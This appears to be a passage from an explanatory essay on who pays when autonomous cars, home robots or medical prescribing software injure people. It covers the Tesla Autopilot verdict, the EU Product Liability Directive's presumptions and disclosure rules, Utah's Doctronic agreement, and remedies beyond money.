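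The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, also supports Tesla. Its *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) objects that the verdict would create a duty to fit non-standard safety features. The worry about hindsight is reasonable, but if common practice were always enough, no manufacturer in a new industry would need to do better than its rivals. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia, who also support Tesla, argue that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), they want the court to overturn the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. That limit would be about $128 million, based on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages.

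Even if the verdict survives, it will not settle how courts should treat a driverless taxi, because one jury's verdict does not bind other courts and the facts would be different. Autopilot is level 2, so McGee had to watch the road, and much of the case concerned what Tesla had led drivers to believe and where it let them use the system. A taxi passenger does not have to watch the road, so a driverless taxi company has no driver to take two-thirds of the blame. That helps the victim, but she still has to show that the software drove badly or that the company was careless, and she cannot rely on evidence that it misled a driver. Punitive damages would also be much harder to win against a company that had tested carefully and could not have foreseen the failure.

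The case shows more clearly how a remedy can depend on access to evidence. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that Tesla had said it could not find important data from the crash, and that an expert hired by the victims then recovered it from a chip in the car. Tesla denied hiding the data deliberately. American courts can order companies to hand over logs and internal emails before a trial, but a victim without a well-funded lawyer might never have recovered the data from that chip.

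### Europe's new product rules and a home robot

European claimants have usually had less power to demand a company's documents. The EU's new Product Liability Directive is meant to help them. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to cover older ones. Under the new directive, software counts as a product whether it is built into a machine, downloaded or used through the cloud, except for free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

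Suppose a family buys a lifting robot in March 2027. In October the manufacturer sends a software update, and a week later the robot loosens its grip halfway through a lift. The mother falls and breaks her hip. She normally has to prove that she was injured, that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The directive helps her with the last two in several ways:

- **Disclosure.** If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
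- **Presumed defect.** The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses to disclose that evidence, if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such an injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- **Presumed cause.** If the robot was defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court presumes that one caused the other.
- **Excessive difficulty.** If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she may need to show only that a defect, its causal role or both are likely.

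The manufacturer can rebut each presumption, for example with logs showing that she pressed the release button. It cannot defend itself by saying that the robot was safe when it left the factory, because the manufacturer controlled the update. If the manufacturer is based outside the EU, she can claim against the importer. Her son's failure to read a warning does not reduce what the manufacturer owes her. If the robot injured a visiting nurse, she could claim too, even though she did not buy it.

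Liability is harder to establish when a robot fails to act. If a home robot does not call anyone when a woman with dementia walks out at 2 a.m., there may be no obvious malfunction, since it may have classified her trip to the door as harmless. Her family would have to show that people are entitled to expect more from a robot sold to watch over her. They should ask for its logs and the manufacturer's tests of night-time exits.

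The manufacturer may also have a defence if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. This could defeat a claim over learned behaviour that no test would have uncovered, which is the situation that most worried Matthias. States may remove the defence for some products, and learning robots are a good candidate.

The directive has to become national law before the woman can rely on it fully. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to do this. Germany's justice ministry published a draft of its new product liability act in September 2025. If her state misses the deadline, she generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, although judges must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists the measures each state has reported.

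A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people bring fault claims over AI, including against the businesses that use it. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A care home that ignored a robot's repeated malfunctions is therefore still subject to national fault rules, which differ between countries.

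### When medical software is wrong

Suppose software renews a woman's blood thinner without asking about a new painkiller, and she has a serious bleed. She has three possible defendants.

| Defendant | What she must show | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Care below that of a competent colleague | He never saw her case, so he owed her no duty |
| Clinic or hospital | Its staff were careless, or it chose or monitored the software badly | It followed the developer's instructions |
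| Developer | The software was defective, or the company tested it carelessly | Software is not a product, or a doctor should have caught the error |

As software replaces the clinician, the first claim weakens and the third becomes more important. Under American Medical Association policy, developers of autonomous medical AI should accept liability for its failures and carry insurance. That seems right, since the developer is the only one of the three who can correct the questions the software asks.

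In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that patients generally cannot use state law to challenge the design of a device that has passed the FDA's strictest review, as implanted defibrillators do. A patient injured by an approved design may therefore have no claim unless the manufacturer broke federal rules.

Utah's agreement with Doctronic preserves patients' right to sue. In the text published by the Utah Department of Commerce, the company accepts full responsibility for monitoring and operating the service, and nothing prevents users or third parties from seeking any legal remedy against the company. Doctronic must also cover claims against the state's AI office and licensing division that arise from its work. The promise not to act against the named prescriber concerns professional discipline, so it does not protect him from a patient's lawsuit. National Law Review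 describes such agreements as "not quite a safe harbor from all liability" and reports that they can include restitution to users.

The agreement also helps a patient find evidence. Doctronic's proposal includes a promise to log every decision point and keep the logs available for review, and the company must report complaints, lawsuits and known adverse outcomes to the state. But the agreement does not set a standard for courts to use in judging the software. The simplest would be the one Widen and Koopman propose for cars. Applied here, it would require the company to pay if a doctor would have been careless to renew the drug on the same information.

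Sweden avoids much of this argument because its patient insurance pays for many avoidable treatment injuries without requiring patients to prove that anyone was careless. The bleeding patient would not have to work out whether the clinician, the clinic or the software had failed her. But if no one looks for the fault, it may go uncorrected and harm other patients, so such a scheme needs a separate body to investigate.

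### What money leaves undone

In 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted principles on remedies for gross human rights violations. The remedies include compensation, rehabilitation, verifying the facts, disclosing them publicly and guaranteeing that the violation will not happen again. A broken leg in a traffic accident is not a gross human rights violation, so the principles are only a model here, but they include remedies that many accident victims want besides money.

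A lawsuit may end in a payment without making much evidence public. Fortune reported in 2024 that Cruise had reached a settlement of between $8 million and $12 million with the pedestrian its car dragged in San Francisco. The public learned what had happened mainly from regulators and from a law firm's report that Cruise commissioned and published. In the Tesla case, by contrast, a trial made the evidence public. Reuters reported that Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer. If Tesla had accepted, much of that evidence might have stayed private.

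Strict liability can make this problem worse. An insurer that has to pay regardless of fault has little reason to explain the crash to the victim, although it may investigate to recover money from the manufacturer. Britain's 2024 Act deals with this by having insurers compensate victims while independent inspectors investigate serious incidents and publish safety recommendations without assigning blame. Engineers may speak more freely to inspectors who cannot punish them. However, the recommendations are not binding, so the regulator has to make sure companies act on them.

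When someone has died, there is a stronger claim to an inquiry because the state has a human rights duty to investigate. The woman with the broken leg has a much weaker right to an explanation. The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made with high-risk AI, but it covers listed uses such as triaging emergency patients, not how a taxi drives.

Regulators could fill this gap through licence conditions. An operator would have to give every seriously injured person a written account of what the system detected, what it did and what the company has changed since. If the company had changed nothing, it would have to say so and explain why. A settlement could keep the amount paid confidential, but it could not conceal the fault. The operator would also have to send the regulator the logs so that the regulator could check the account.
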